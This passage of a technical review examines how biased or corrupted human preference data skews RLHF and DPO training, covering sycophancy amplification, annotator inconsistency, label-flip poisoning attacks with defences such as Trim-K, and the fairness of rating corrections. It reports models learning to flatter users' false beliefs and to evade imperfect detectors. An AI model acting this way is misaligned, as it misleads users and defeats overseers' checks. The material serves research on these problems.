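where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every reward changes only Z, so general leniency cancels out here too, but a bias towards a particular feature does not.

Suppose that answers with and without some feature are equally good, but the ratings overvalue the feature by 0.2. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means evaluators choose the answer with the feature 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the developer subtracts 0.4 where 0.2 was needed, training divides the odds by 7.4 instead. For a model that starts with the feature in 20% of its answers, the results are:

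| Penalty strength (β) | Odds multiplied or divided by | Share with the feature, no correction | Share with the feature, correction of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | 0.5% |

Correcting in the wrong direction does more damage than not correcting at all. If evaluators undervalue the feature by 0.2 and the developer subtracts another 0.2, the odds of the feature appearing fall by a factor of 55 at β = 0.1, and it almost disappears.

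The effect depends on the feature's starting share too. If one answer in a thousand had the feature before training, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise its share to only 0.7%. Real training only approximates the formula, because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and the training algorithm may stop before reaching the maximum.

A comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, shows how a reward model can come to overvalue a feature. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. It was correct, but also longer and more cautious. We can't tell from this vote alone which of these properties led the rater to choose it, and a reward model may learn to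 reward all of them.

### Inconsistent and strained annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency was associated with a difference in direction, whereas averaging would remove it if it were only noise. They compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

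They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The ratings covered only seven pairs of prompts, three of which had equivalent meanings. On those three, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across all seven pairs of prompts, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent, but this overstates the problem because in the other four pairs one prompt really was more harmful.

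The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when recruiting.

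These results show that choosing which annotators to include can shift the ratings in one direction, but not which ratings are closer to the truth. Consistent annotators may be too strict, and consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. People who rate near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could explain part of the correlation. Removing inconsistent annotators is in effect a correction towards strictness, so the developer needs the same evidence for it as for any other correction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

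Working conditions might also create a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured the effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers don't know how well it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

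In one of their examples, 20% of the comparisons come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, say from 50% to 53%. The reward model learns an advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the supportive answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

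Such a small shift would be hard to detect, especially if annotators who work under the same conditions give similar answers. A thousand independent annotators would measure a preference to within about 3 percentage points. If the thousand instead worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they would provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. The margin would grow to about 14 points, while the shift would stay the same size.

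Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift during a work session or after a run of distressing prompts. If preferences stayed stable after the analyst adjusted for changes in topic, instructions and model version, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Some of these tests need records that only the companies have.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

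Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) provide more direct evidence about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, they use the training formula to work out when it grows. For a given prompt, training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(R/β) is higher over the starting model's agreeing answers than over its correcting answers.

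If the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards of the two groups gives the same result. With a weaker penalty, this comparison can mislead, because exp(R/β) gives high rewards far more weight than low ones. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0.4, and the tenth is absurd and has a reward of −4.5. The average reward for agreement is −0.09, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to favour correction. But at β = 0.1, training eliminates the absurd answers and strongly favours the other agreeing ones, which raises the odds of agreement by a factor of about 49.

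Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that supported the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

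They then sampled several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, so the average reward predicted the direction of the change in practice. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, though this comparison involved only one pair of models.

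The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by giving a model different instructions, and they didn't control for length or warmth of tone, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may have been a preference for an encouraging style. The reward models also scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts, so a uniform penalty on agreement would be unnecessary for many of them.

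The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is a penalty just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate. If A is the average of exp(R/β) over agreeing answers and C the average over correcting ones, the amount to subtract from the reward of an agreeing answer is

β log(A/C) if A is larger than C, and 0 otherwise

If the two groups differ only by a bias of 0.2, this subtracts exactly 0.2. They prove that no other policy meeting this limit stays closer to the result of ordinary training, but they didn't test the method. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) did reduce sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several answers.

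This penalty works in only one direction, which makes sense when everyone agrees that endorsing a false belief is bad. But for features such as length or caution, a developer may not know whether more or less would be better.

### Training on corrupted or uncertain preferences

Researchers have published many methods for training on unreliable comparisons. Most modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Which methods help depends on whether the errors are random flips, a minority of corrupted labels, or a bias that most evaluators share.

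Random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. If evaluators would choose an answer 70% of the time but 20% of all labels get flipped at random, the recorded share is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Robust DPO, or rDPO, reverses this calculation. With a flip rate of ε, the loss that training tries to reduce becomes

((1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label)/(1 − 2ε)

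*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as a realistic rate for most annotation. At a rate of 0.5, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero, as it is in the inverse formula for approval rates.

rDPO makes a shared bias worse. Suppose evaluators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time and no labels have been flipped. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% will train the model as if evaluators chose the longer answer (0.55 − 0.20)/0.60, or 58%, of the time. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 29 instead of 7.4. If 20% of the labels really had been flipped, rDPO would recover the evaluators' preferences, including their bias.

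Label smoothing, used in a method called cDPO, treats every label as less certain during training. With a smoothing rate of 20%, the 55% preference becomes 53%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 3.3. But the same smoothing reduces a deserved 70% preference to 62%, so it weakens good judgments as well as biased ones.

Other methods try to identify unreliable labels. *PORT* (2026) describes Filtered DPO, which uses a reward model to discard comparisons with small or negative margins, and Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to comparisons that seem unreliable. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is reversed and weights both directions accordingly. These methods can help when bad labels conflict with the rest. But when labels share a bias, they agree with one another, and a method that looks for outliers may discard the accurate labels instead.

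*CompassDPO* (2026) tests several methods on safety comparisons with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. Every method did worse as the flip rate rose, with noticeable drops for cDPO and rDPO at the higher rates. Dr.DPO was the best of the existing methods, and the paper's new method, CompassDPO, did better still at every rate. CompassDPO weakens updates that conflict with the preference the model has learned so far. This helps when occasional labels are wrong, but it would protect a bias the model had already learned.

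An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than random flips would. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that the developer knows an upper limit, K, on the number of flipped labels. For the simple class of models they study, the effect of flipping a label depends on how different the two answers' features are, and the developer can calculate this effect before training. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons where a flip would have the largest effect, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

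The test of Trim-K used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far each trained model was from one trained on the original labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest effects, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. This was the most favourable case for Trim-K, because it removes the same comparisons that the attacker had chosen. When the attack aimed to produce a particular model, the distance was 0.118 for trimming combined with an extra penalty for changing the model, and 0.130 for the penalty alone.

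When the data are clean, Trim-K discards good comparisons. K must be high enough for the guarantee to hold, but setting it any higher discards more comparisons than necessary. Yang and colleagues found that their defences could do more harm than good when fewer labels were flipped.

Other methods train for the worst case within some range. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that the usual versions, which consider every data distribution close to the observed one, tend to be too conservative and hard to optimise. It also describes an approach that builds a set of plausible reward functions and trains the model to do well under the least favourable one.

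The published tests described here used random flips or attacks, so the last column of this table follows from how each method works and not from experiments:

| Method | Random flips | Corrupted minority | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | Reduces overconfidence | Not designed for it | Shrinks it along with real differences in quality |
| rDPO | Removes their average effect if the flip rate is right | Not designed for it | Preserves or enlarges it |
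| Filtering and reweighting | Reduces their influence | Helps if the bad labels stand out | Leaves it in place or strengthens it |
| Trim-K | Limits their effect, at a cost | Limits the effect of up to K flips | Limited only if it changes at most K labels |
| Worst-case training | Covers them if the range is wide enough | Same | Same |

Models with a separate bias for each annotator, such as BA-DPO, can correct for individual bias, but they cannot estimate from comparisons alone how much bias the annotators share.

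### Penalising movement in either direction

Worst-case training becomes less conservative if the developer guards only against the biases that cause concern. Suppose the measured reward is R = θ + cx, with quality θ, feature x and bias coefficient c as before, and the developer knows only that c lies between −d and d.

Write ΔR for the rise in average reward from the starting model to the trained one, and Δx for the change in the average of x. The true improvement is then

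Δθ = ΔR − cΔx

If training has increased x, the worst case is that evaluators overvalue it, with c = d. If training has reduced x, the worst case is c = −d. Either way, the guaranteed improvement is

ΔR − d|Δx|

For example, suppose average reward rises by 0.15 and the share of answers with the feature rises from 20% to 60%. If the bias is at most d = 0.2 in either direction, the guaranteed improvement is 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.07. It would be the same if the share had fallen by 40 points. The guaranteed improvement reaches zero when d equals ΔR / |Δx|, which is 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 here.

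The developer can build this protection into training by maximising the guaranteed improvement minus the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. To do this, the developer subtracts c × x from every reward and adjusts c during training, raising it, up to d, when the model's outputs have more of the feature than the starting model's, and lowering it, down to −d, when they have less. Leaving the model unchanged scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. The trained model is therefore at least as good on average as the starting one, provided the bias is within the stated range and the rewards have no other error.

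This table shows the effect for a feature that starts at 20%, with d = 0.2 and β = 0.1, when answers are otherwise equal:

| Measured advantage of the feature | Share after ordinary training | Share with the penalty on movement |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| −0.1 | 8% | 20% |
| +0.1 | 40% | 20% |
| +0.2 | 65% | 20% |
| +0.3 | 83% | 40% |
| +0.5 | 97% | 83% |

Any measured advantage or disadvantage up to 0.2 could be due entirely to bias, so the model's use of the feature doesn't change. Larger ones still have an effect, reduced by 0.2.

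The penalty has a large downside if the feature really does improve quality. Suppose the feature makes answers better by 0.2 and the evaluators are unbiased. Ordinary training would raise its share from 20% to 65%, improving average quality by 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. With the penalty, the share stays at 20% and the whole improvement is lost.

The penalty can also give up a larger possible gain to avoid a smaller possible loss. If the measured advantage is 0.1 and d is 0.2, the true advantage lies between −0.1 and +0.3. Ordinary training would raise the share to 40%, which could lower average quality by up to 0.02 or raise it by up to 0.06. Using the penalty here suits a developer who must not release a model worse than the current one, but a developer who thought both extremes equally likely would expect better results from ordinary training.

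Better evidence reduces d, which makes the penalty smaller. For example, paired versions of the same answers might show that c lies between −0.1 and +0.3. The developer can then apply the midpoint correction discussed earlier, subtracting 0.1 × x from the rewards, and use the penalty with d = 0.2 for the remaining uncertainty.

The penalty also has gaps. It applies to the average of x, so a model could write longer answers to medical questions and shorter ones to coding questions without being penalised. If the evaluators favoured length on one topic and disliked it on the other, the guarantee would fail. The developer can add a separate penalty for each topic or each suspected feature, but with enough penalties, training will hardly change the model.

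The developer also has to measure x during training. Counting words is easy, but detecting agreement or undue confidence usually requires another model. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. The model being trained could then learn to sound more confident in ways the detector misses, and the measured value of x would not change.

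## Whether people accept the rule

An accurate aggregation rule achieves little if people work around or abandon it. Evaluators who dislike a rule can change their scores to offset it. People affected by the decisions, such as users or a team whose model fails a review, can refuse to trust the results. The organisation running the evaluation can drop the rule the first time it blocks something important.

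A developer has to think about perceived fairness, meaning how fair a rule seems to the people who apply it or are judged by it. A rule can be accurate without seeming fair, and vice versa. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, university admissions and layoffs, so applying it to human feedback on AI is an inference.

### Evaluators who add back what the developer subtracts

Suppose an output deserves a 6 and the evaluators are unbiased, but the developer thinks they are lenient and announces that 1 point will come off every score. The evaluators think a final score of 5 would be wrong, so they give the output a 7, and the final score is 6, which is correct. But if the developer now compares the ratings with trusted labels, the evaluators will look exactly 1 point too lenient and the rule will appear justified, even though it created the bias it was meant to remove.

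More generally, let b be the evaluators' bias when they expect no correction, c the correction they expect, and a the share of it that they add back. The measured bias is b + ac, and the error left after correction is

b − (1 − a)c

Many developers would measure the bias in each round of ratings and use the result as the correction for the next round. Starting from a correction of 1 point, this gives:

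| Evaluators' own bias (b) | Share added back (a) | Correction in rounds 1 to 4 | Error left in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Half | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | −0.06 |
| 0 | All | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| +0.2 | All | 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | +0.2 |

The developer's mistake gradually disappears if evaluators add back only half of the correction, but it becomes permanent if they add back all of it, because every new measurement then confirms it. In the last row, the evaluators are in fact slightly lenient, and the correction grows every round without ever removing their 0.2 points of leniency.

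Adding back the whole correction looks harmless in the third row only because every evaluator does it. If only half of them do, an output that deserves a 6 ends up with a 6 from some evaluators and a 5 from the others, so its result depends on who judged it. Also, on a scale that ends at 10, evaluators cannot add a full point to an output that deserves 9.5, so outputs deserving 9.5 and 10 both end up with a 9.

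These figures are hypothetical. The image experiment by Christensen and colleagues provides some related evidence, because pairs in it only partly offset a stricter rule. That would correspond to *a* between 0 and 1, but the participants were responding to a voting rule, not a subtraction.

A developer can measure the offset *a* directly by telling a random half of the evaluators that a correction will apply to their scores and comparing the two groups' scores for the same outputs. With 100 evaluators in each group, one score from each, and a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.14, so an offset of half a point would be easy to detect.

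The developer can also remove the incentive by estimating the correction from the same round of ratings. If evaluators add k points to every score, the average and the measured bias both rise by k, so the final result doesn't change. This works only if the outputs with trusted labels are a random sample and the evaluators don't know which ones they are. Otherwise, evaluators could score those outputs honestly and inflate the rest.

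### Leventhal's criteria

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. They apply to the rating of AI outputs as follows:

| Criterion | Application to ratings of AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rule applies to every output and every evaluator, and does not change from week to week |
| Bias suppression | The evaluators' interests and preconceptions do not affect the result |
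| Accuracy | The decision rests on good information |
| Correctability | Someone can challenge a wrong decision and have it changed |
| Representativeness | The procedure takes account of the people whom it affects |
| Ethicality | The procedure is compatible with accepted moral standards, for example about deception |

Consistency and bias suppression can conflict. Subtracting the same amount from every score treats all outputs alike, but correcting for a feature such as length changes some scores more than others. Suppose a short answer and a long one both deserve a 7, and evaluators overrate long answers by 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from the long answer's score suppresses the bias and makes the two scores equal, but the rule penalises one kind of answer.

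If evaluators actually underrate long answers by 0.3, the same correction doubles the bias and still treats the two kinds of answer differently, so it fails both criteria.

The best argument for treating every output alike is that anyone can check whether the developer has done so. Checking a correction requires knowing the bias, and whoever chooses the size of the correction may have an interest in the result. A company that ranks its own model against competitors could always find a plausible bias whose correction helps that model. People across the political spectrum also seem to support consistent rules. Kuhn and Osaki (2023), in *When is Discrimination Unfair*, explain their respondents' views with a model of two groups. One group, mostly self-described conservatives, values employers' right to decide, and the other cares about overall welfare. Both groups also value applying the same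 fairness rules regardless of race.

The best argument for correcting biased scores is that treating the scores identically does not treat the outputs identically. If long answers start with an undeserved 0.3 points, leaving the scores alone preserves that advantage. Supporters of affirmative action, which gives extra help in hiring or admissions to groups that have faced discrimination, similarly argue that considering group membership corrects an imbalance that biased assessment had already created.

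The second argument depends on knowing the direction of the bias. If the developer has good evidence of that direction, correcting for the bias is fairer and more accurate. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell whether a correction would reduce the bias or increase it, and the case for treating all outputs alike is much stronger.

A median avoids the conflict because it applies the same rule to every output and limits the influence of a biased minority. Hiding an irrelevant feature from evaluators also satisfies both criteria, and people seem to approve of it. Kuzub (2024), in *AI-powered hiring process perceived as more fair when blind to race*, reports a behavioural experiment in which people thought better of a hiring algorithm after learning it was blind to characteristics such as gender and race.

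### Attitudes to corrections in hiring

Affirmative action is the most thoroughly studied case of a correction for suspected bias. *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment* (Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 35 years of research, covering at least 126 independent samples and 29,000 people. It examined how attitudes varied with a programme's structure, the characteristics of the people judging it, and how the employer presented and justified it. The results generally fitted theories based on self-interest, on concern for fair procedures and on racism.

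Not all of these motives apply to AI ratings. Few people feel as strongly about answer length as they do about race or their own careers. But a company whose model writes long answers has an interest in opposing a length correction, and evaluators may care about fair procedures even when they have nothing to gain.

Whether people accept a correction depends on its form as well as its size. Kravitz and Platania (1993), in *Attitudes and Beliefs about Affirmative Action*, surveyed 349 students, who favoured recruitment, training and attention to applicants' qualifications, and opposed quotas and preferential treatment. The more weight a measure gave to demographic status, the more the students opposed it. By analogy, evaluators may accept clearer instructions or a more varied panel more readily than points added to or subtracted from their scores.

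People who object to a correction on grounds of fairness can be sincere, depending on the policy, though a developer might suspect them of defending their own prejudices. *Policies to redress social injustice* examines whether such objections to affirmative action reflect prejudice, and Son Hing, Bobocel and Zanna (2002), in *Meritocracy and Opposition to Affirmative Action*, describe an earlier test by several of the same researchers. People's belief in rewarding merit, but not their level of prejudice, predicted opposition to a programme that could favour less qualified candidates. Prejudice did predict opposition when a programme respected merit.

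Son Hing and colleagues then asked whether people who care about merit would accept a correction if they thought the existing assessments were biased. They measured the views of 108 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. About a month later, the students evaluated a hiring policy that they believed a real company was considering. Under this policy, any woman, member of a visible minority or physically challenged applicant above a minimum standard would be hired ahead of other applicants, even better qualified ones.

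The students opposed the policy on the whole, with an average opposition of 5.21 on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect of believing that workplaces discriminate depended on how strongly they believed in merit:

| Belief in rewarding merit | Change in opposition for each extra point of perceived discrimination |
|---|---|
| Strong | −0.99 (p < 0.01) |
| Weak | −0.16 (not significant) |

Perceived discrimination was measured on a five-point scale, and students typically differed from the average by about half a point. A rough calculation from the published coefficients puts opposition among strong believers in merit at about 5.9 if they saw little discrimination and 4.9 if they saw a lot. Those who saw a lot were more willing to accept the correction but still leaned against it.

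These results are only correlations, and students who saw more discrimination may have differed in other ways, such as their politics. A second study therefore tried to change students' beliefs about discrimination. Some students responded to statements that were easy to agree with, such as that discrimination sometimes occurs, and others responded to statements that it always occurs. The researchers expected the first group to notice how often they had agreed and conclude that they saw a lot of discrimination. This study also supported the hypothesis that people who value merit make concessions when they perceive bias.

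This is encouraging but also a reason for caution, because a questionnaire's wording is not evidence about discrimination. If a developer can make people more willing to accept a correction by making them think evaluators are biased, their acceptance doesn't show that the correction moves scores in the right direction. A developer who sincerely but wrongly believes evaluators are lenient could win support for a rule that makes the scores worse.

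The reason given for a correction may also have little effect on whether people accept it. Stanford Magazine's *Justification Experiment* (2012) describes a survey that asked whether the law should require large companies to give a certain number of jobs to Black people. Among white respondents, 21% agreed when they heard no reason and 22% when they heard that Black people were underrepresented in the company. Some respondents may have been unmoved because an unequal result doesn't by itself show what caused it, and others may have already made up their minds.

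Without other information, people may still treat equal results as the fair default. Kagal (2026) reports a study in which 85 participants judged machine-learning models in a hypothetical medical setting. They preferred models that produced equal outcomes when the models performed equally well for different groups, or when participants had no information about performance. But they did not equate fairness with equal outcomes in general, and their judgments changed when performance differed between groups. This suggests that a developer with a suspected bias may persuade people more by showing how accurate evaluators are on each kind of output than by showing that one kind wins more often.

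### Rejection by a panel

Adding evaluators may make a decision less acceptable to the people it goes against. Kouchaki, Smith and Netchaeva (2015), in *Not All Fairness Is Created Equal*, compared reactions to identical decisions by groups and by individuals. In two studies, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it less fair if a group had made it. People who received a favourable or neutral decision saw no such difference. A third study traced the effect to people's negative associations with groups, which the mere presence of a group brought to mind.

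The researchers also surveyed recently laid-off workers from many organisations. Those laid off by a group were marginally more likely to call the decision unfair, and marginally less likely to endorse the organisation, than those laid off by one person. This evidence is weak because the workers were not randomly assigned to be laid off by a group or by one person, and because "marginally" usually means that a result just missed statistical significance.

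The finding is surprising because people also seem to trust groups to be impartial. Earlier studies found that people think groups are less likely to be influenced by biases, according to Zanella in *Why We Don't Like Decisions Made by Groups*, a Bocconi University press release. Being seen as impartial may therefore not be enough to make a group's rejection seem fair.

The full release, which TherapyToronto reposted, suggests that concealing whether a group or an individual made a decision might sometimes be better. This would be poor advice for someone evaluating AI systems, because outsiders can't check a result if they don't know how many people judged the output or how they voted. Discovering that a developer had hidden this could also reduce their trust more than the use of a panel did.

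### Seeing the votes and hearing the reasons

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studies "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result. Participants gave interviews, voted, or did both, then answered questions about the process. They wanted more information about how a decision came about. In one version, seeing how people had voted was the main reason participants gave for considering the process legitimate.

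Some participants who could both express their views and vote called the process "really fair", but others worried that nobody had seen their contribution. One wanted a guarantee that every profile would reach a minimum number of voters. Another asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass", and some wanted a chance to revise their proposals. Participants also had questions about the AI system, including how it had been programmed and what biases it had.

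One participant said their trust depended on the result: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Like the experiments on groups, this suggests asking the people a decision went against whether they accept the rule, because approval from everyone else is easy to get. These individual comments show what people may want from a process, but not how much any change would increase acceptance.

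People can also like what a rule produces without accepting the rule. In the Twitter survey described earlier, both Democrats and Republicans found notes more helpful when the Community Notes method had selected them. The respondents rated notes, so their answers don't show whether they would trust the method after it rejected a note they supported.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its 101 participants judged the principles that two algorithms had produced for governing AI behaviour, not the algorithms themselves. They answered separate questions about which set of principles they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the US population. A developer could ask evaluators the same two questions about an aggregation rule, since someone may dislike a rule's effect on their own scores and still think it right for everyone.

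### Support in principle and exceptions in practice

Even people who support a correction may not apply it. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Why decision makers support diversity policies but do not select disadvantaged applicants* summarises research by Munguia Gomez and Levine with admissions officers, technology employees who had hiring experience, and members of the public. People endorsed policies that favoured disadvantaged applicants, but their choices between individual applicants did not match those policies, even when they understood exactly how the policy would work. The researchers attribute this to people thinking about fairness differently when they consider an individual than when they consider a group.

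The same gap could undo an asymmetric rule for approving AI outputs. For the lenient panel described earlier, requiring four votes out of five had an expected cost of 0.173 per output, against 0.477 for requiring three. The two rules differ only for outputs with exactly three approvals. Managers who support the four-vote rule may still make an exception for one of these outputs because most evaluators approved it. If they do this for half of such outputs, chosen without regard to quality, the expected cost rises to 0.325. If they always do it, the organisation is using the three-vote rule in practice.

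An organisation can count these exceptions. If there are many, it is no longer following the rule it chose. This doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, but reconsidering it is better than continuing to decide case by case.

### Steps a designer can take

The developer should announce the rule before anyone sees the scores. This makes it harder to choose a correction to get a preferred result, and it lets evaluators object early. But if the developer announces a fixed subtraction, evaluators have a reason to raise their scores to offset it. The developer can avoid this by publishing the method for calculating the correction and estimating the amount from that round's trusted labels. This advice is based on the incentives described above and Leventhal's emphasis on consistency, not on a test with evaluators of AI.

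The announcement should give the real reason for the rule. One possible reason is a difference in harm, such as that releasing an unsafe output would do ten times as much harm as withholding a safe one. Giving this reason doesn't imply that anyone has poor judgment. Another is a suspected bias, such as that the evaluators are too lenient. That claim needs evidence, which the developer should publish. Confusing the two reasons makes the rule hard to revise, because new evidence about leniency should change a correction for bias but may have little bearing on a rule based on harm.

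Some evidence, mainly from Son Hing and colleagues, suggests that the reason given for a rule affects whether people accept it, but it doesn't show that people prefer a reason based on costs. Popular assumptions about which reasons persuade people can also be wrong. Knight and Hebl (2005) note in *Affirmative Reaction* that many people expect emphasizing the benefits of diversity to win support for affirmative action from those who don't gain by it, but that earlier research had found little evidence that it does.

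Publishing the tipping point may also make a result easier to accept, since people who disagree about the bias can all use it. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* wanted reasons and information about bias but did not see a tipping point.

Appeals meet Leventhal's criterion of correctability, and some of the same participants asked for something similar. But usually only people whose outputs were rejected appeal, so appeals make a rule more lenient. Suppose a panel approves 90% of good outputs and rejects 70% of bad ones. If it judges 1,000 outputs, half of them good, it wrongly rejects 50 and wrongly approves 150, making 200 mistakes. If every rejected output then goes to a second panel that is equally accurate and errs independently, the second panel approves 45 good outputs but also 105 bad ones, which raises the total to 260 mistakes.

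More accurate reviewers would help less than one might expect. If they judged 95% of both good and bad outputs correctly, hearing every appeal would reduce mistakes from 200 to 170. Having them recheck the 600 approved outputs instead would reduce mistakes to 80, because this panel makes most of its mistakes by approving bad outputs, and nobody appeals against those. A developer who offers appeals should therefore also recheck a random sample of approvals. This sample would also show whether the panel is lenient, provided the reviewers don't share its bias.

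Finally, the developer can set a date for reviewing the rule and say in advance what evidence would change it. For example, a correction could expire after six months unless 100 new trusted labels, chosen at random, again show that evaluators are lenient. There is a statistical reason for a review, because the size and even the direction of a bias can change with the model and the task. A review may also make people more willing to accept the rule, because those who think the developer has the direction wrong know when they can present their evidence, and managers have an alternative to making exceptions.
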